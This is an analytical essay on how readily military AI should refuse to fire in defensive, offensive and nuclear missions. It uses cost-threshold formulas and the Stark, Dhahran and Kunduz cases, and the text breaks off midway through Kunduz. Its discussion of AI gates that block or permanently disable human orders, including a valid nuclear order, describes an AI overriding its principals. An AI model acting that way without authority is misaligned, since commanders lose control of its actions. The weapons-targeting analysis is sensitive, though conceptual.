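# When military AI should refuse to fire: balancing the errors in defensive, offensive and nuclear missions

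## Two kinds of refusal error and what sets the balance

Armed forces use software to detect objects in the air, at sea and on land, classify them as hostile or harmless, recommend weapons and, in some air-defence systems, fire them. Some legal scholars would add the ability to refuse. Such software would check an order or a planned engagement against the law, the commander's instructions and its own sensor data, and would not fire if the check failed.

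A military AI that can refuse to fire can make two kinds of refusal error. Wrongful compliance means carrying out an order or engagement that the system should have refused, such as launching at a passenger plane. False refusal means declining an order or engagement that was lawful and justified, such as holding fire on a missile that then hits a ship. Designers could easily eliminate either error alone by making the system always refuse or never refuse, but it is harder to choose a setting between those extremes and decide whether it should change with the mission.

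In a defensive mission, a ship or base uses its weapons to stop an incoming attack. A frigate's point defence, the guns and short-range missiles that protect one ship, may have only seconds to stop an anti-ship missile. In an offensive strike, the attacking side picks the target and usually the moment, as when an aircraft sets out to bomb a building that intelligence officers take for a command post. In a nuclear mission, the AI has to judge an order, such as a launch message that reaches a submarine just before the submarine loses contact with headquarters. How readily the AI should refuse in each mission depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do. A first guess is that defences should fire readily, offensive strikes should be easy to stop, and a nuclear launch should need more certainty than either.

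### What counts as a refusal

A machine refuses to fire only when it receives an order or detects a target, evaluates it, and withholds fire because the evaluation came out against firing. A ship's defence can also fail to fire because the crew switched it off, its radar failed, or the ship never carried it. Making the system less inclined to refuse would not prevent the resulting hit in any of these cases. A missed engagement is any real attacker that the defence did not fire on, whatever the reason. Only some missed engagements are false refusals, so a count of defences that failed to fire overstates how often a refusing system would have been at fault.

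The land mine is the opposite extreme. It has a crude autonomy, since it detonates when the pressure on its plate passes a set limit, but the people who lay it make every judgement in advance. Grimal and Pollard (2021) point out in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that it cannot refuse to detonate.

Nuclear engineers make a related distinction between reliability and safety. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping warheads safe and under control, defines reliability as the probability that a weapon performs as its designers and the military intend. It defines safety as preventing a nuclear detonation in all circumstances except when the President directs one. One safety device is the "weaklink", a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in a fire or crash, so the warhead can no longer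 detonate. Neither a melted weaklink nor a warhead that fizzles after a valid order counts as a refusal, because the weaklink prevents a detonation without judging any order and the fizzle is a reliability failure.

### Where a refusing AI could sit

An AI could stand in one of three places, and the same mistake has different consequences in each.

An AI adviser warns a person, who then decides. TWZ's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US officers discussed this role for AI in nuclear command and control at a 2025 symposium. They described AI as a support to the people in the system and stressed that a machine alone would never decide to use the weapons. An adviser's bad warning becomes a refusal error only if the human follows it.

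An AI can act as a gate between the order and the weapon. Grimal and Pollard give the example of a fighter pilot who has decided to shoot. Before the missile launches, software repeats the pilot's legal assessment, perhaps using information the pilot lacks, such as the position of friendly troops where debris is likely to fall. It can then block the shot. They add that a malfunction matters less here than in an autonomous weapon, because a gate cannot authorise force. They are right about wrongful compliance, since a gate that fails to block a shot leaves the pilot where he would be without it. But their argument does not cover wrongful refusal, which leaves him unable to fire in a dogfight.

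As a controller, the AI runs the weapon itself. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile comes close to this. The journalist Kelsey Atherton writes in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that Army doctrine now requires a human decision to fire on aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, while crews typically leave the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home on radar. In automatic mode the system fires without a separate order for each shot, so refusing means breaking off an engagement that its rules would otherwise complete.

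Grimal and Pollard also work out what a gate should do. Their test starts with authentication: did the order come from someone entitled to give it? Next come three checks from the law of war, which run continuously. Is the target a military one, is the expected civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and has the attacker taken all practicable precautions? The last stage compares the order with other treaties and with the rules of engagement, the national instructions on when troops may use force. An order that fails at any stage meets one of three responses:

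- Passive refusal: the system tells the order-giver what it has found and lets him give a similar order.
- Active refusal: the system rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones.
- Preventative refusal: the system rejects the order and puts safeguards in place against similar orders.

Passive and active refusal are similar, since both leave the order-giver free to try again. In a passive refusal the system queries the order, and in an active one it rejects it. Preventative refusal is a much bigger step, because the block outlasts the order that caused it. If the system was wrong to refuse, a passive refusal delays action for as long as it takes to repeat the order, while a preventative one may disarm the unit for the rest of the fight. If the system was right, preventative refusal works better, because a determined commander can get past a passive refusal by insisting.

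For the fighter pilot, Grimal and Pollard recommend passive or active refusal. For a nuclear launch they recommend passive refusal, partly because they doubt that any state would accept preventative refusal, which they concede looks like the obvious choice. Humans would still make the strategic decisions, and the AI would give the commander a word of caution, something like a "gut feeling". They also want the check as high in the chain of command as possible, perhaps in the briefcase that travels with the US President, because once an order has gone out to several launch sites, one crew may disobey it while another fires.

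A gate that can only refuse passively is much like an adviser, which may make it politically possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. A gate that queries the commander fits that principle easily, but one that could block a valid presidential order would be hard to reconcile with it.

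### The threshold

In decision theory, the standard way to decide whether a system is sure enough to go ahead is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies this rule to software that sorts cases into two classes. Under the rule, acting as if something were true can be sensible even when it is probably false. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the rare fraud would cost so much.

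Let p be the probability that an engagement is justified: that the target really is hostile and lawful or, for an order, that the order is authentic and lawful. Let W be the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of wrongly holding fire. Going ahead does harm only if the engagement is unjustified, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire does harm only if the engagement was justified, so its expected cost is p × M. Going ahead is the better choice when

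(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of W to M, since doubling both leaves it unchanged. People can therefore use the formula without assigning a value to a life, as long as they can judge how many times worse one error is than the other.

The result assumes that the system chooses once between exactly two options, with no chance to wait, ask or fire a warning shot. It also assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate, so that nine in ten of the engagements it rates at 90% are justified, and that both kinds of harm can be measured on one scale. M is the loss expected after all other defences have acted, so if a second layer would stop half of the missiles that the first lets through, M halves.

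The formula also assumes that correct decisions do no harm, or that the analyst has already subtracted any harm they do. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different outcomes from different baselines by mistake. Suppose a ship would lose 37 sailors if it wrongly held fire on an attacker, and kill 290 passengers if it wrongly fired on an airliner. The threshold is 290/327, or about 89%. If an analyst enters the 37 deaths as a harm of wrongly holding fire and also enters 37 lives saved as a benefit of rightly firing, he counts the same sailors twice. This doubles M to 74 and lowers the threshold to about 80%.

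### Four worked cases

The figures below are illustrative, although some of them borrow real death tolls.

| Engagement | W | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned missile closing on a ship | 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| Possible airliner approaching a ship | 290 | 37 | about 89% |
| Offensive strike on a building | 42 | 2 | about 95% |
| Nuclear order | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 99.9% |

In the missile case, a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor on a decoy or a stray drone, while failing to fire may kill a crew, so the system should fire even if the track is 98% likely to be harmless. In the airliner case, W is the number of people who died when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and M is the number of sailors killed when Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark in 1987. For the offensive strike, W is the death toll of the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan,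 and M is small, assuming the attacker can strike another day. The nuclear figures are rough stand-ins for "very many deaths" and "far fewer".

The missile case and the airliner case are both defensive and could involve the same ship in the same minute, yet the threshold is about 1% for the missile and about 89% for the airliner. The airliner's threshold is much closer to the offensive strike's than to the missile's. The two defensive thresholds differ because of what the object would be if it were not an attacker. W is tiny if it would be a decoy and enormous if it would be a passenger plane. A system with a single "defensive" threshold of 1% would fire on aircraft it rates 95% likely to be airliners.

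The thresholds also vary a lot within each mission. If the ship facing the possible airliner stood to lose 290 sailors instead of 37, its threshold would fall to 50%. If the building in the offensive strike held a rocket crew about to kill 420 people, the threshold would fall from 95% to about 9%. The nuclear figure is the least certain. Someone who believes that deterrence depends on crews who always obey will set M far above 1,000, which lowers the threshold; if M equals W, it is 50%. Engineers also need thousands of realistic cases to tell a system that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, and no country has thousands of real launch orders to learn from.

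Nuclear strategists call the demand for near-certainty in both directions the always/never dilemma, a term coined by the political scientist Peter Feaver. In the Department of Defense handbook's version, a weapon must "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and never otherwise. The handbook limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Scott Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible (reproduced in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Measures that serve one requirement can weaken the other. For example, an AI that checks launch orders makes a forged order less likely to succeed but gives a valid order one more way to fail.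 US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has the armed services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*). False refusals would lower that estimate but obedience to a forged order would not affect it, so the two failures are not equally visible.

The formula does not include the base rate, which is the share of detected objects that really are hostile, or of orders that really are justified. The base rate affects the decision through p. Elkan proves how to correct a probability when only the base rate changes. Suppose engineers tuned a classifier on data in which half the tracks were hostile, and it now rates a track at 90%. If only one track in a hundred is hostile where the ship sails, the corrected probability is about 8%. That is still high enough to justify firing on something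 that is either a missile or a decoy, but far too low to justify firing on something that may be an airliner. Even with a correct threshold, a crew can make the wrong decision if its software still assumes the old base rate.

### Should costs alone set the threshold?

Many lawyers and moral philosophers would reject this argument before any calculation. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) criticises what he calls the Balancing Approach, under which the certainty a soldier needs before attacking depends on the military and humanitarian losses at stake. He argues that it ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and that it would let soldiers intentionally kill individuals who are almost certainly civilians. The formula would allow such killings too. If the target is one person instead of an unmanned missile, and W stays at 1 and M at 100, it permits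 killing someone who is 98% likely to be a civilian.

Haque's remedy is to set a minimum standard under which a soldier may not attack a person without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant, however much is at stake if the soldier holds fire. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with how much harm an error would do, but killing weighs more than letting die. For targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, he demands conclusive reason in all but rare cases. A reply, *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), would set the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, roughly "more likely than not", and objects that giving killing extra weight above the minimum counts the same consideration twice.

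Both proposals fit into the formula. Extra weight for killing multiplies W, so if a death the ship causes counts double, the airliner threshold rises from 89% to 94%. A minimum replaces the formula's threshold whenever that threshold is lower. It does not affect the airliner case at 89%, or the missile case so long as every innocent explanation of the track is also unmanned. It matters when many more sailors are at risk, because with 2,000 sailors against 290 passengers, the formula alone gives a threshold of about 13%, and a ship that followed it would fire on an aircraft that was 87% likely to be an airliner. A minimum of 50% would prevent that, but would sometimes expose 2,000 people to a real attack. Anyone who sets thresholds for a crewed warship has to decide which of those results is easier to accept. Some minimum seems well justified wherever a mistake would kill people, although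 its exact level is harder to defend.

The law leaves room for this choice. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it has a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Read literally, this would rule out almost every attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that states have never read it so strictly and that attackers may sometimes strike despite some doubt. They reject a fixed threshold of certainty and say the certainty required depends on the situation. They too use formulae, but they insist that these are aids to thought and that targeting should not become a mechanical calculation. That advice is hard to follow with an AI that can refuse to fire, because its designers have to write down some number or rule, even if a commander can adjust it later.

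### Moving the threshold and improving the information

Lowering the threshold for firing means missing fewer attackers but firing on more harmless aircraft, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose the software scores every track, and the scores of attackers and of harmless aircraft form two bell curves whose centres are one and a half standard deviations apart. These curves overlap too much for any threshold to keep both errors low. A threshold low enough to miss only 5 of every 100 attackers will also fire on about 56 of every 100 harmless aircraft. If the designers raise it until the software fires on only 11 of every 100 harmless aircraft, it will miss about 40 of every 100 attackers.

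Better information moves the curves further apart. With the centres three standard deviations apart, the system can miss the same 5 attackers while firing on only about 9 harmless aircraft. The improvement might come from a working IFF system (identification friend or foe, the coded radio signals by which an aircraft answers a query about its identity), a data link to headquarters, or a longer look. Atherton reports that Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses suggested unmanned systems should use "tactical patience" or move closer to see whether a threat exists. The closer look improves p, and because only the machine is at risk, unlike on a crewed ship, M is small and the threshold for firing is already high.

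Deferral, or waiting to ask a person, is another way to get information, and the same arithmetic shows when it is worthwhile. If the system puts the chance that the possible airliner is attacking at 80%, firing at once would cause 58 expected deaths (20% of 290) and holding fire about 30 (80% of 37), so holding fire is better under the formula. An answer that settled the question would avoid those 30 expected deaths. If a short delay lowers the chance of stopping a real attacker by only one tenth, it adds about 3 expected deaths, and the system should ask. If the answer would come only after the missile had struck, deferring would lead to as many expected deaths as refusing.

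## The view that defensive systems should fire readily

Commanders who call off an air strike can usually order it again the next day, but a ship whose crew wrongly holds fire against an anti-ship missile may be burning within two minutes. The objects a crew has to judge usually have nobody inside, so a mistaken shot would waste only an interceptor. Supporters of ready fire add that the crew has too little time to settle its doubts by asking someone.

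Because time is short, someone has to decide in advance what the system will do when it is unsure, but the lack of time doesn't determine what it should do. The case for firing rests on the harm each kind of error would do, which puts the confidence needed to fire at about 1% for an unmanned missile and about 89% for a possible airliner, however few seconds are left. The view is therefore strongest for missiles and drones, but it relies on the system telling them apart from crewed aircraft. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistook allied aircraft for missiles.

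### How long the crew has to ask

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. The maximum detection range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the missile's height, both in metres. For an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5, that is 25 km. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 83 seconds.

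The crew can't use all of that. Suppose they want to stop the missile at least 6 km out, so that the close-in gun has time to fire if the interceptor misses. Suppose the interceptor averages 600 metres a second, and the system needs ten seconds to confirm the track over several radar sweeps and ten more to classify it. These are round assumptions, not a particular ship's figures.

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
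|---|---|---|
| Missile comes over the horizon at 25 km | 0 | 83 |
| Missile's last 6 km | 20 | 63 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 6 km | 10 | 53 |
| Confirming the track | 10 | 43 |
| Classifying the track | 10 | 33 |

Thirty-three seconds is enough time for an officer already watching the track at the console to answer, but too little for anyone who has to come from another room. It also allows only one shot. If the crew want time to see whether the first interceptor misses and then launch a second, they have to fire the first much earlier, which leaves about 11 seconds to answer.

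The margin disappears if the radar first picks up the missile at 15 km. Against a missile flying at 900 metres a second, the crew is about nine seconds short, even if no one stops to ask a question.

Even in the easier case, asking puts lives at risk. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of stopping the missile, two shots stop it 91% of the time. A question that leaves time for only one shot therefore lowers the chance of stopping a real attacker by 21 percentage points. With 37 lives at stake, that is about 8 more expected deaths, or fewer if the gun or a jammer might still save the ship. The answer could save the crew only an interceptor or two. For a track that can only be a missile or a decoy, deferral does more harm than good unless an attack is very unlikely or interceptors are very scarce.

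### USS Stark, 1987

An Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The United States was not at war with Iraq, and the ship was in international waters, well outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's inquiry, and the copy of its report that the Department of the Navy (2018) released describes the attack almost minute by minute. A House committee also investigated, but U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* treats the Navy's account as more authoritative because Sharp's team cross-examined everyone involved, while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

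The crew had plenty of warning about the fighter. They received a radar plane's report of it at about 20:00, and at 20:15 the captain told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence in his absence, to keep a close eye on it. Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. At 21:03, when the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait".

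Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship from about 32 nautical miles away, inside the Exocet's nominal range of 38. Nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The pilot fired his first missile at about 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for a vessel. At about the same time the tactical action officer saw on radar that the fighter had changed course, sent for the captain and ordered radio warnings. The first missile struck at about 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

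The defences were in no state to use those two minutes:

- The close-in gun was in stand-by from start to finish. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50.
- The weapons control post was vacant. The officer who went to fill it at 21:07 found the ship's second-in-command in the chair and had to ask him to get up.
- The launchers for chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar, were unarmed. A sailor had to go outside to arm them, which took about 45 seconds.
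- The equipment that should have detected and tracked aircraft automatically was out of order.

The gun had also intermittently failed one of its system tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. They never turned the ship to give their weapons a clear line of fire, and nobody gave an order to engage.

The rules of engagement did not prevent the ship from defending itself, since they let a captain use force against an imminent threat and stated that the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack". The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that Sharp blamed serious command deficiencies and the captain's "laxness", and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. The newspaper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the captain and the weapons officer received reprimands and left the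 Navy.

The Stark's gun was in stand-by and evaluating nothing, so no machine on the ship refused to fire. The closest thing to a false refusal came from the tactical action officer, who looked at the track, decided that the fighter would fly past harmlessly, and held off on even a radio call.

If the gun had been in automatic mode, its targets would have been two unmanned missiles, and the argument for ready fire is strongest in that case. The fighter was a harder case because it had a pilot and belonged to a country at peace with the United States. Shooting it down at 21:05 would have required far more certainty than shooting at the missiles at 21:08. The crew used several measures short of firing late or not at all, including calling the pilot, locking a fire-control radar on to his aircraft and arming the chaff. An AI adviser could have prompted all three using information the ship already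 had, which was that the aircraft was now on a nearly constant bearing at a shrinking range, and how far an Exocet can fly.

### Dhahran, 1991

A Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia was guarding an air base on 25 February 1991 when an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile came down on an American barracks, killing 28 soldiers. Another 97 people were wounded, and the battery launched nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined the software and traced the failure to the way it kept time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) allows the error to be followed step by step:

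1. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, and stored the count as a whole number.
2. To predict where a missile would be next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 bits. Each tick therefore came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second.
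3. The shortfall grew with every tick. It was 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.
4. When the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer worked out a small region of sky, the range gate, where the object should appear next. It ignored everything outside the gate, and finding the object inside confirmed that it was a Scud.
5. A Scud travels at about five times the speed of sound, so a small error in time moved the gate a long way. The gate was 55 metres off after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100.
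6. Once the gate had shifted by half its width, after about 20 hours, the system could no longer track a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had known of the drift since 11 February, when Israeli crews sent data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. But officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

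Dhahran was a tracking failure, although its mechanics look more like a refusal than the Stark's do. The software ran a check before engaging, and a real attacker failed it because the radar was searching the wrong piece of sky. The system therefore never reached the decision of whether to fire at the Scud, and a lower threshold would not have helped because there was no track to aim at. A refusing AI that relied on the same clock would have failed in the same way. To do better, it would have needed to account for how long the system had been running and to treat an empty gate after a promising first detection as a reason to alert the crew.

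The two attacks, which killed 65 people in total, are good evidence that a missed engagement can be disastrous, but not that machines hold fire too often.

### The local-defence exemption in US policy

American policy builds in part of this view at the point where officials approve new weapons. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most of them need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. A local-defence system can skip both reviews if it meets these conditions:

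- An operator supervises it and can override it.
- It selects and engages only "materiel targets", meaning equipment.
- Its purpose is to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, which come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one.
- It defends an installation with personnel, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board.

The second condition is that the system must not select people as targets. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive put this more bluntly, allowing such systems to engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The condition limits the exemption but doesn't ban weapons that select people, since a developer could still apply for senior review of one. It also gives little protection to people inside a target. On a plain reading, a piloted aircraft is materiel, so a system that shoots at aircraft could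 qualify for the exemption alongside one that shoots only at missiles, even though the two need very different thresholds for firing.

The 2023 text adds an exemption for supervised systems that defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This exemption doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack. The case for it is weaker, because a missed engagement may mean the loss of only a machine.

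An exempt system must still meet the rest of the directive. Its developers must test it against opponents who use realistic countermeasures. It must keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This amounts to a modest duty to refuse or defer that applies to defensive systems too. The directive sets no firing threshold, and exempting a ship's defences from a review in Washington is a much smaller concession than letting them fire on a 1% chance.

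Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, regards the exceptions as loopholes. It points out that senior officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and that by 2019 no weapon had reportedly had to go through it. This is a fair criticism of the review as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the unreviewed systems were unsafe.

The directive may change. In early June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva (*El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft by Lundgren and Wood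 (2026) dated 3 November, still takes its American definition from the 2023 text, so that version was probably still in force that autumn. In December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A revision could also have happened without the public knowing. The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public learned of it from a Bloomberg report in June. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries that report and quotes the doctrine's forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

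Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used similar reasoning about delay in a memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo covers getting equipment to units and does not change the rules for firing it.

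### Falling debris

One objection is that a shot at an unmanned object can still kill people. Lundgren and Wood mention debris that falls on inhabited areas when a weapon designed to engage only equipment hits its target. An interceptor that misses also falls to the ground, where it could hit people. If either kills someone, a wrongful engagement does much more harm than wasting an interceptor.

The objection about falling debris is sound over a city and weak at sea. Adding debris deaths to the threshold calculation shows how much the location matters. Debris falls whether or not the target was a real attacker. Let D be the average number of deaths from a shot's debris, M the number of deaths a real attacker would cause if nobody stopped it, and p the chance that the attacker is real. Firing leads to D expected deaths, and holding fire leads to p × M. If the shot always works and the interceptor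 costs nothing, firing is better when p is greater than D/M.

For a ship in open water, D is close to zero, and so is the threshold. In a harbour where debris would kill two people on average and the missile would kill 37, the threshold is about 5%, which still favours firing readily. But if a small drone would kill one person on average, and the debris from shooting it down over a block of flats would kill half a person on average, the threshold is 50%. A defence that fired at every doubtful track would then kill more people than it saved. Supporters of ready fire can reply that crews should intercept further out, over water or empty land. This reduces D but gives crews less time to examine the target.

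### Decoys and the magazine

The other objection is that an enemy can exploit a low threshold by sending cheap decoys until the ship has no interceptors left. The directive lists decoys, along with jamming and spoofing, among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes.

Suppose a ship has 30 interceptors and faces 100 tracks, of which 20 are missiles and 80 are decoys. Each interceptor stops whatever it is fired at. The software sorts tracks as poorly as in the first example of overlapping curves, where a threshold that missed only 5 in every 100 attackers also led to firing on about 56 in every 100 harmless objects. At that threshold, the ship would need about 64 interceptors, more than twice as many as it has. With a higher threshold, it would miss 27 in every 100 attackers, fire on 19 in every 100 decoys, and use about 30 interceptors.

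| Setting | Shots wanted | Missiles stopped if tracks arrive in random order | Missiles stopped if all the decoys come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 64 | 9 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Low threshold, better sensors | 26 | 19 | 19 |

The ship stops more missiles with the higher firing threshold, although it is more likely to let any given missile pass. If the decoys come first, a ship with the low threshold runs out of shots after about 54 of them. Better sensors, which put the curves for missiles and decoys three standard deviations apart instead of one and a half, solve most of the problem because the ship can then fire readily at missiles without wasting many shots on decoys.

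A 1% threshold makes sense only while the ship has interceptors to spare, because wasting one then does almost no harm. When the ship might run out, the crew has to weigh the chance that an interceptor saved now would later stop a missile that would otherwise get through. If that chance is 30%, and the later missile would do as much harm as the present one, the crew should fire only at tracks more than 30% likely to be real. With a full magazine and a small raid, the chance is close to zero and the original argument holds.

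Crews can also respond to doubtful tracks with something cheaper than an interceptor, such as jamming, chaff or the gun. They can hold the gun's fire until an object is close, by which time many decoys will have fallen short or flown past. But this leaves only the last few seconds to fire, and a gun can engage only a limited number of targets in that time.

The exemption in Directive 3000.09 gives saturation attacks as a reason to let a machine act under supervision. In these attacks, people are least able to approve each shot and the defender is most likely to run out of interceptors. A system built for them needs a firing threshold that rises when interceptors run short and falls again as the raid ends.

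## The view that offensive strikes should be easy to refuse

An attacker usually chooses when to strike. If an AI wrongly blocks an air strike on a real ammunition store, the store will probably still be there after someone has checked, and the aircraft can come back. But if the AI wrongly allows a strike on a hospital, the patients' deaths can't be undone. On this view, an AI should therefore stop an offensive strike whenever it has a reasonable doubt about the target, and leave people to resolve the doubt afterwards.

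The argument is good for targets that stay put. It weakens when the target is about to move or when soldiers are dying while they wait for the strike.

### What a delay costs

The threshold formula compares W, the cost of a wrongful engagement, with M, the cost of wrongly holding fire. An attacker who holds fire loses the target only if he can't strike it later. Let V be the value of destroying the target, measured in the same unit as W, such as the lives the target would otherwise cost. Let r be the probability that the attacker can find the target again and strike it. Then

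M = (1 − r) × V

and the strike should go ahead only when

p > W / (W + (1 − r) × V).

In the earlier example of an offensive strike, W is 42 and M is 2. That value of M fits a target worth 10 that the attacker has an 80% chance of striking later. If the attacker has no later chance, M is 10 and the threshold falls from about 95% to about 81%.

| Value of the target (V) | Chance of striking it later (r) | M | Threshold |
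|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 81% |
| 420 | 0.8 | 84 | 33% |
| 420 | 0 | 420 | 9% |

For the target worth 10, losing the second chance lowers the threshold by about 15 percentage points, but the attacker still has to be fairly sure. A fleeting target justifies firing on weak evidence only if it is also very valuable compared with the harm a mistake would do.

The calculation also depends on what happens after the refusal, which does little harm only if someone uses the delay to get new information. Suppose the attacker has an 80% chance of finding the target again, but the AI approves a justified strike only half the time on the second look. Then r is 0.4, M is 6 and the threshold is about 88%. If the AI keeps refusing for the same reason, r is zero, and the attacker can't strike even if it finds the target again.

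### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as hospitals do. They must also do so if the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

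The protocol has no matching duty to carry out a lawful attack. An attacker who wrongly holds fire may disobey his superiors or lose a battle, but he does not break Article 57. This supports the view that strikes should be easy to refuse.

The support is limited. The duty to stop begins when the problem "becomes apparent", which takes more than a slight doubt. The protocol also defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so Article 57 applies to a frigate's missiles as well as to a bomber. The two missions differ in what checks are feasible, because a crew with an hour to watch a building can check far more than a crew with 33 seconds to judge a missile. The law therefore requires more checking when there is more time, and offensive strikes usually, but not always, allow more time.

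Grimal and Pollard argue that future commanders will have to use AI as part of their duty to take precautions, and will ultimately have to respect its decisions not to follow orders. They compare such an AI to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. A faulty override is much less dangerous when the strike can wait, because the aircraft can circle or go home.

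### Kunduz, 2015

At 02:08 on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship, a plane that circles its target and fires from its side, began shooting at a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. It fired 211 rounds in about 30 minutes. Military investigators counted at least 30 dead, but Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital, later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

The crew meant to hit an Afghan intelligence service compound about 400 metres away, which Afghan troops planned to take from the Taliban. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the mistake from cockpit recordings, video and interviews.

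The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, so the crew had missed their usual briefing. They also had no copy of the no-strike list, a database of protected sites that had included the hospital since October 2014. Headquarters emailed them a file showing the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before they received it. Over Kunduz, they flew a wider orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate.

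The crew and the American ground team then missed a series of chances to stop:

1. The ground team's coordinates led the crew to an open field. The crew searched nearby, found a large compound about 300 metres away, and asked whether this was the target. It was the hospital. The ground team, who couldn't see either compound, said yes within about 15 seconds.
2. The crew reported nine people in the compound, and the ground team immediately declared them hostile. The crew could not see anyone carrying a weapon but never passed this on.
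3. The gunship moved directly over the city, and a sensor operator entered the coordinates again. This time they led to the correct compound. He told the others that he wanted to be "100% sure" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy" and the pilot did not respond. Nobody told the ground team that the coordinates pointed to a different building.
4. The crew asked for a description instead. The ground team described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The crew decided that this fitted the hospital, which had a covered gate on that side. The real target had its only vehicle gate on the south.
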